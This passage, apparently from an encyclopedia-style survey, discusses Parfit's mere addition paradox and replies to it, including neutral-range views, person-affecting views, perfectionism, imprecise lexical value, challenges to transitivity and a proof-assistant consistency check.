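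Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that two outcomes can be on a par without a conflict of values. He counts them as on a par, which is one way of being neither better nor worse nor equally good, if it is permissible to prefer either. One person might welcome new people only if they live above level 2, and another only if they live above level 4. Rabinowicz thinks it dogmatic to insist that at most one of these preferences is permissible. Nebel objects that this doesn't explain why both are, since we would need some reason to prefer the smaller population and nobody has supplied one. He also asks why adding people should make the comparison imprecise only when their lives are good, since two people at −1 are plainly worse than one person at −1. According to Nebel, Parfit had suggested in drafts that differences in numbers make outcomes only imprecisely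 comparable, and dropped the claim partly because of these arguments. Broome's objection seems right unless someone can say what counts against adding a person with a good life.

Broome has another objection, which he considers more serious. If adding people is neutral, then adding them while also harming someone should make the outcome worse. Suppose Adam is at 30 and Eve at 40 in one outcome, while in another they and a hundred added people are all at 3. If the neutral range runs from 1 to 3, neither outcome is better, so the addition has cancelled out a disaster for Adam and Eve. Rabinowicz answers that adding people is neutral only in the sense that it makes the world neither better nor worse. It doesn't leave the world's value unchanged, so we shouldn't expect it to leave the badness of a disaster intact. He adds that Broome's own theory, which has a single critical level in a vague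 position, makes it indeterminate whether the disaster is bad overall. This is a fair reply to Broome, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the result.

At the end of his paper, Rabinowicz suggests placing the range differently. Lives within it would be neither better nor worse than non-existence for the people who have them, and only lives above it would be worth living. Adding a life worth living would then always make the outcome better, which removes the Sadistic Conclusion. But this view accepts both mere and benign addition, so the argument still leads to a vast population with lives just above the range. Rabinowicz does not find that repugnant, because the range separates these lives from bad ones. Nebel replies with the example of a lizard whose whole experience is two minutes of mild pleasure. Its life seems worth living because it contains nothing bad, but only barely.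 On Rabinowicz's view, enough such lizards would be better than any number of people with excellent lives.

Sakamoto's own proposal avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. He scores each population by adding two terms. The first rises with people's welfare but never passes a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of their welfare levels (the *n*th root of the product for *n* people), which he sets to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. A huge population of lives barely worth living gets a limited amount from the first term and almost nothing from the second, so it cannot outscore every smaller population. Adding people with bad lives reduces the first term and makes the second zero, so it is never better than adding people with good lives.

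Sakamoto keeps transitivity and the equalizing step of Parfit's argument but gives up the premise about addition. He even gives up the much weaker claim that adding someone at level zero need not make things worse if everyone else gains enough. On his view, one extra person at level zero could ruin a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people, which he himself calls unacceptable. Benign addition fails too. In Huemer's case, the geometric mean drops from 100 to about 1.05, and if the other term can only range from 0 to 10, it cannot make up the difference.

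### People who would not otherwise exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. Adding people does not make them happier than they would have been, because otherwise they would not have existed. This explains why B's greater total happiness need not make it better than A.

Narveson's view supports the premise about A+. The extra people's existence is bad for no one, so A+ is not worse than A. A benign addition is an improvement, since it benefits the original people. The equalizing step then benefits half of a fixed population more than it harms the other half, which supports the judgement that B is better than A+. If the original people would be worse off in B than in A, the view also supports the judgement that B is worse than A. It helps to explain why all three of Parfit's beliefs are attractive, but it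 gives us no way to decide which to reject.

Parfit rejects the underlying principle that only effects on particular people matter. If we use up natural resources, people in the distant future may be much worse off than the people who would have lived if we had conserved them. But our policy also changes who is born, so it is worse for none of those future people, who would not otherwise have existed. We still have a reason to avoid it. Some philosophers think a more careful principle could avoid this objection. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham proposes one that he says handles such cases and also solves the mere addition paradox.

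### Choices instead of outcomes

Boonin-Vail (1996), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, argues that the serious moral challenge comes from a version of the paradox that concerns choices. It seems worse to choose B than A, no worse to choose A+ than A, and better to choose B than A+. He solves this version by saying that choosing A+ is no worse than choosing A if those are the only options, but worse if B is also available. He concludes that we can leave Parfit's own paradox unsolved without moral difficulty.

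Parfit accepts the solution to the version about choices and offers a simpler defence of it. Suppose a woman can have a child with a mild handicap or no child at all, and neither choice is worse. If she could also have the same child without the handicap, it would be wrong to have the child with the handicap. Having no child would still be permissible, because she would not have failed to help any child. As in the case of the stranger's arms, adding an option changes how the original two compare.

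Parfit denies that this makes the original paradox harmless. He asks why it would be worse to choose B if B is not a worse outcome than A. Boonin-Vail argues that A is the safer choice, because Parfit's argument cannot show that B is better and A might be. Parfit replies with a benign addition. If the people in A are slightly worse off than the better-off group in A+, it is hard to deny that A+ is better than A, and B is better than A+. Boonin-Vail would then have to say that it is worse to choose B even though B is the better outcome. Choosing the better outcome can be worse, for instance if it violates a moral constraint, but there is no such constraint against having more than two children.

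Even for choices, Boonin-Vail has to accept that the order in which we compare options can change the result. In *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, Stewart finds that the paradox persists if we assume Path Independence, which roughly means that we can split our options into groups, choose within each group and then choose among the winners, and the result won't depend on how we split them. Suppose we first choose between A+ and B. B wins but then loses to A, so only A is left. If we start with A and B instead, A wins, but we may then choose A+, because it is no worse a choice than A when those are the only two options.

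What we compare an outcome with might also affect how good it is. In the conference paper *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, Rendall (2012) argues that the paradox arises because it involves two types of aggregation, weighing goods within a single life and weighing some people's interests against other people's. He holds that the right method depends on which outcomes we are comparing. He considers J, J+ and K, three outcomes partway down the alphabet. Lives in J are clearly satisfactory, while lives in K are slightly worse and may not be satisfactory. He thinks it reasonable to prefer one life in J to any number of lives in K, and concludes that J is better than K, however many people K contains. J+ adds people with poor lives to J, and Rendall thinks it is at least as good as J. In his view, the poorer lives don't spoil the better ones, just as a Norman Rockwell in a local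 museum doesn't diminish the *Mona Lisa*, and it would be pointless to reject J+ for the sake of an equality that benefits no one.

When we compare J+ with K, however, we can no longer ignore how much welfare K contains, because the poor people in J+ would gain from a move to K. K is therefore better than J+. Rendall accepts all three judgements and concludes that "better than" is not transitive, though he suggests that transitivity may fail only in cases that involve creating people.

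## Can equalizing or transitivity be rejected?

If adding people does not make things worse, someone who still believes that B is worse than A must deny either that equalizing A+ would be an improvement or that "better than" is transitive.

Equalizing is hard to object to because it leaves the number of people unchanged, and the worse-off people gain more than the same number of better-off people lose. Huemer argues that such a change could fail to be an improvement only if equality were itself bad, which almost nobody believes. But his axioms concern only the value outcomes have because of people's welfare. He sets aside justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue by assuming the outcomes are comparable in those respects. Someone could therefore agree with him about welfare and still object that equalizing destroys something else of value.

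### Elitism and perfectionism

The Elitist View holds that what matters most is how well off the best-off people are. It would justify rejecting the equalizing step, but Parfit finds it morally monstrous. In his 1986 essay he suggests Perfectionism instead, the view that a change that destroys one of the best things in life can make the outcome worse, even if it greatly benefits people on balance. The best things, in his sense, are the best kinds of creative activity and aesthetic experience, the best relationships between people, and whatever else does most to make life worth living.

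The two views differ in a case where the best things in B are even better than those in A, and people in B are worse off only because each of them has fewer of these things. People in B hear good music a few times in their lives, while people in A often hear music that is nearly as good. Parfit says he would then stop believing that B is worse. An elitist would still believe that B is worse, because nobody in B is as well off as the people in A.

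Parfit starts with a choice about his own life, between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity with nothing bad in it and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. Each drab day would be worth living, so their total value would eventually exceed any finite amount. Parfit would still choose the century, and he thinks it would be the better life. He denies that the two kinds of value lie on one scale. Cardinal Newman similarly believed that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least sin.

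In the series from Alpha to Omega 100, the perfectionist can object to a step in which one of the best things disappears. Parfit imagines that Mozart's music is lost in the move from Alpha to Beta and Haydn's in the move to Gamma, followed by Venice and then Verona. The argument assumes that the best-off lose only a little at each step, yet it may seem that people who lose Mozart must lose a lot. Parfit answers that many extra performances of Haydn could nearly make up for the loss of a few performances of Mozart.

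The perfectionist has to object at the start of the series, before Mozart, Haydn and Venice are lost. Near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and in the next outcome an even worse one. Nobody could plausibly refuse great benefits to the worst-off people to preserve the slightly less bad performance.

But objecting at the start is also difficult. Newman could rank sin and pain as he did because they are so different. Mozart and muzak also seem very different, but Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak. Parfit thought most other good things also lie on a fairly smooth continuum. If so, it is hard to believe that some amount of the best is worth more than *any* amount of what is nearly as good. He admitted that Perfectionism sometimes seemed crazy to him, but he did not see how else to avoid the Repugnant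 Conclusion.

### Zones instead of a boundary

Parfit returned to the continuum problem in 2016 with an example about human development. Some people live the best lives possible for someone who stops developing at age 12, others the best possible for someone who stops at 11, and so on down to newborn babies. Parfit found it hard to believe that, at any point in this series, some number of lives of one kind would be better than any number of lives of the next kind. But he also thought that enough of the best adult lives would be better than any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures.

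If all these values were precise, the two beliefs would conflict, because "not better than" would be transitive. If no kind of life was superior in this way to the next, the first could not be superior to the last. Parfit replies that neighbouring outcomes in the series are at most imprecisely equal, so neither "not better than" nor "not worse than" is transitive. There are zones of lives that are imprecisely equal in value, rather than one sharp boundary, and between these zones it may be indeterminate whether one life is better than another.

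Parfit calls this the Imprecise Lexical View. Each life worth living makes the world better, and its value does not shrink as more such lives are added, but no number of lives of much lower quality is better than many excellent ones. This seems contradictory if we picture value as a line, because the total value of the lower-quality lives would have to rise without limit and also stay below a fixed point. Parfit concludes that we should not picture value this way.

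Parfit first used the view against a direct argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. That argument assumes that enough extra people can make up for any slight loss in everyone's quality of life. The argument from mere addition instead supports this trade-off with two further premises, one about adding people and one about equalizing. Parfit therefore has to reject one of them, and he rejects the one about equalizing.

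This is easiest to accept when the loss of quality is huge, as in his example where the best lives fall from level 200 to level 2 and there is no more art, science or deep friendship. (He leaves open whether we should nevertheless bring about the worse outcome, for the sake of the many people who would gain.)

Rejecting equalizing is much harder in Parfit's last example. A contains N people at level 100. In Raised A Plus, N people live at 101 and a million times as many live at 95. Everyone then moves to 99. For each person who loses 2, a million people gain 4, and Parfit has to deny that this is an improvement. He says only that the two outcomes are imprecisely equal, because the best things in life are slightly worse in the second. He concedes that this is not plausible in itself, but thinks it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. A year later, however, he wrote that we cannot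 reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible, which is what he seems to do here.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, think the new view improves on the old Perfectionism, which explained why the end of the series was bad but made it look crazy to reject any particular step. They also apply the new view to the version with the caves. Suppose people in the good centuries accept a slightly lower quality of life to stock the caves, and for two thousand years the people who live there are far better off as a result. On Parfit's view, they say, this future is no better than one in which nobody stocked the caves. That is hard to believe, since here too the only reason for denying that it is better is a slight loss to the people who are best off.

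In the original paradox, A+ is merely not worse than A. If A+ and B are imprecisely equal, B can still be worse than A, and the contradiction disappears. But imprecise equality isn't enough after a benign addition, because A+ is then *better* than A. Anyone who thinks that A is better than B must conclude that A+ is also better than B, and so that equalizing makes things worse. Parfit doesn't claim this about Raised A Plus, so he must accept that a population about a million times as large as A's, all at level 99, would not be worse than A.

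### A minute of ecstasy

Parfit's view may still lead to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* describes a population, Short-lived Z, whose lives are as good, moment by moment, as the lives in A, but last only a minute. Each member might live one minute of a life in A, with the memories a person in A would have at that point. A life of eighty years contains about 42 million minutes, so if Short-lived Z has more than that many people for each person in A, it contains more life of the same quality. Because the quality is the same, Fanciullo sees no room for imprecision, and he concludes that on Parfit's view Short-lived Z is better than A.

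He then adds a hundred drab years to each of these lives and spreads the minute of ecstasy throughout them. The extra years are worth living, and everyone would rather have them than die after a minute. Fanciullo concludes that the new population is better than Short-lived Z, and therefore better than A. Yet it is almost the same as Z, except that each person's drab century includes a total of one minute of ecstasy.

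One might object that the drab years lower the average quality of each life. Fanciullo replies that if the average were what mattered, adding a little torture to a life could be better than adding a great deal of drabness. He also does not think that the drab lives and the one-minute lives are imprecisely equal, because imprecision arises when we give up one kind of value to get another, and here we only add value. He compares the change to giving an investment banker some mildly rewarding writing to do on the side.

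The first step is the weaker part of the argument. Parfit's examples of the best things include deep loves, achievements and bringing up children well, and these take years. A person who exists for one minute with memories of raising a child has not raised one. If such things make the lives in A so good, a one-minute life is not of the same quality, however it feels. Fanciullo's argument works better against someone who thinks the best things are experiences. But Parfit does not make much of this difference. He says the Repugnant Conclusion would be significantly less repugnant if the lives were excellent and very short.

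### Temkin's case against transitivity

All three of Parfit's beliefs can be true if "better than" is not transitive. Temkin (1987), in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox*, argued that the paradox gives us a reason to think it isn't. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that inequality is not bad if it comes about only because extra people exist. Then it doesn't count against A+ when we compare A+ with A. But the same people exist in A+ and B, so the inequality does count against A+ in that comparison. The inequality in A+ and the larger benefits to the worse-off in B together make B better than A+. When we compare A with B, there is no inequality to consider, so we may decide that B's greater total does not make up for its lower quality of life.

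The three beliefs would be harder to hold together if we treated the inequality the same way in every comparison. If we always counted it, A+ might be worse than A. If we never counted it, we would have less reason to think that B is better than A+, though the larger benefits would still be a reason. Temkin gives the name Essentially Comparative View to the general idea that what matters in judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. On the rival Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains.

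An obvious reply is that the gap between the two groups in A+ is equally wide whether we compare A+ with A or with B. If it is regrettable that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, it is unclear why this would stop being regrettable when the alternative is that they never exist. We can still prefer that they exist, because the good in their lives may matter more. Parfit, whose remarks about mere addition suggested the idea, later decided that how the inequality arose makes no difference to how bad it is. Anyone who agrees with him cannot use Temkin's reason for thinking that the relevant considerations change between the two comparisons.

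But other arguments against transitivity have nothing to do with equality. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes one from Stuart Rachels. The first outcome is a year of excruciating agony, the second is a hundred years of slightly less intense pain, the third is ten thousand years of pain slightly less intense than that, and the last is 10<sup>50</sup> years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, but the year of agony seems worse than any length of mild pain. Temkin has a similar series that ends with one extra mosquito bite a month.

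Persson doubts that the Essentially Comparative View explains such a series. In the mere addition paradox, inequality is relevant to one comparison and not to another, but in a series of pains only intensity and duration seem to matter at every step. He suspects that Temkin assumes a change in what matters merely because transitivity seems to fail. Persson prefers to explain the failure by imprecision in the pains themselves. A first stimulus might hurt as much as a second, and the second as much as a third, because our nerves cannot register the differences, even though the first and third differ enough for us to feel it.

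Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, answers that this can't be right if an outcome's value depends only on what it contains. If the first and third outcomes differ in value, the second can have the same value as one of them, but not both. This seems correct about exact sameness of value. Parfit's imprecise equality avoids the problem because it is not exact sameness. But then "better than" can remain transitive, and the series gives us no reason to reject transitivity.

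### Fixing the options

In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield accepts for the sake of argument that an outcome's value can depend on the alternatives, but replies that we should then test transitivity with the alternatives held fixed. Temkin's three judgements have the form "A is better than B when these are the only options", "B is better than A+ when these are the only options", and so on. No single set of options produces all three, so they don't violate transitivity in this sense. When A, A+ and B are all available, one of them may be best, and our judgements about pairs may no longer hold.

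In a 2022 paper on the paradox, Johann Frick also makes betterness depend on context. Parfit's question about the ninth century applies to such views. If nobody was choosing between states of the world, it isn't clear which alternatives should affect their value.

Handfield's reply also doesn't fit the reason Temkin gives. According to Temkin, we ignore the inequality in A+ when we compare it with A because the extra people do not exist in A. They still don't exist in A when B is available, so the intransitivity would remain with all three options available. Handfield himself describes a relation whose intransitivity doesn't depend on which other objects are available. Suppose that the taller of two objects wins if their heights differ by at least two inches, and otherwise the heavier one wins. Let three objects be 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 200, 190 and 180 pounds. The first beats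 the second and the second beats the third on weight, but the third beats the first on height.

The example shows that such a relation is possible, but not that "better than" is one. Handfield's main reason to doubt that it is one is practical. If "better than" is transitive within each set of options, every finite set has at least one option that is not worse than any other. Without transitivity, every option might be worse than another, and it is hard to see how we could then choose on the basis of what is better. He thinks that if value is essentially comparative, accepting that some outcomes are incommensurable would be less of a problem than giving up transitivity. Gustaf Arrhenius has also proved versions of the paradoxes about what one ought to choose, so giving up the transitivity of "better than" does not resolve them.

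### The money pump and the four outcomes

Huemer gives two arguments for transitivity. The first is the money pump. Suppose a planner thinks A is better than B, B is better than a version of A+ in which the original people are slightly better off than in A, and this A+ is better than A. If she has A, she will pay a small sum to exchange it for A+, another to exchange that for B, and a third to get A back. She has then paid three times to end up with A, and someone could repeat the offers until her money runs out. Some philosophers, including Rachels, reply that it may not always be rational to choose what one thinks is better. Huemer says they offer no reason for this apart from the belief that transitivity fails.

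The money pump is less of a threat to someone who holds only Parfit's three original beliefs. She thinks A+ is not worse than A, but she need not think it better, so she need not trade A for A+. Handfield points out that a person can avoid being pumped by keeping what she has whenever neither option is better. Under this rule, she would pay to go from A+ to B and from B to A, then stop.

Huemer's second argument uses four outcomes, each better than the next, with the last better than the first. Here is such a cycle, with figures that are not his:

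| Outcome | People and welfare level | Why it might seem better than the next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | Higher quality of life |
| B | 20 billion at 85 | Everyone is better off |
| Lower B | 20 billion at 84 | Equality, with a higher total and average |
| Benign A+ | 10 billion at 101 and 10 billion at 60 | Better than A, by benign addition |

Huemer assumes that if one thing is better than a second, and a third is better than a fourth, then the first and third together are better than the second and fourth together, provided that no relationship between the things combined affects their value. Imagine two unconnected planets. In one combination, the first planet has A and the second has Lower B. In the other, the first planet has B and the second has Benign A+. A is better than B, and Lower B is better than Benign A+, so the first combination is better. But B is better than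 Lower B, and Benign A+ is better than A, so the second combination is better. Each combination would then be better than the other, which is impossible.

A follower of Temkin can answer that the condition about relationships does not hold. She ranks Benign A+ above A because the people in A also exist in Benign A+ and are better off there. If the two populations live on different planets, they are different people, and nobody in A is better off in Benign A+. The inequality in Benign A+ may then count against it, and the second half of the argument fails. Rachels cannot give this answer, since his comparisons of pain do not depend on who exists.

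### A computer check

One might weaken transitivity instead of rejecting it. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to test several weaker conditions. They encoded three premises: A is better than B, A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+. In their system, A, A+ and B are descriptions that can be true in many possible worlds, and the conditions apply to the ranking of worlds. One description is better than another if the first is true in some of the best worlds where either is true, and the second is true in none of them.

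The results depend partly on what counts as "best". A best world can be defined as one that is at least as good as every other, or as one that is merely not worse than any other. A third rule, from the philosopher David Lewis, does not assume that there are any best worlds.

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | At least as good as all | Not worse than any | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
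| Acyclicity | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | Consistent | Inconsistent if the worlds are finite in number | Consistent |
| Interval order | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Transitivity | Inconsistent | Inconsistent if the worlds are finite in number | Inconsistent |
| Transitivity, with all worlds comparable | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

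Here transitivity applies to "at least as good as". Quasi-transitivity requires only that "better than" is transitive, and acyclicity requires only that "better than" never forms a cycle. An interval order makes all worlds comparable but allows "equally good" to be intransitive, as when small differences go unnoticed. In the second column, the premises can be consistent with transitivity or quasi-transitivity only if there is an endless chain of ever better worlds in which B is true. Parent and Benzmüller consider this solution questionable because, under that column's rule, endless chains can make everything obligatory.

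The result for quasi-transitivity may look surprising, since Parfit's proof relies only on the transitivity of "better than". It is possible because each description can be true in several worlds. If there were just one world for each population, quasi-transitivity would make A better than A+, so A+ could not be at least as good as A. Acyclicity could still hold, because A can be better than B, and B better than A+, while A+ and A are equally good. Transitivity fails in this case, but there is no cycle of better outcomes.

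Parent and Benzmüller also infer that A+ is at least as good as A from the claim that it is not worse. Parfit would reject this inference because he thinks two outcomes can be imprecisely equal. The original proof shows that his weaker belief, that A+ is not worse than A, still conflicts with his other two beliefs unless "better than" fails to be transitive among the three populations.
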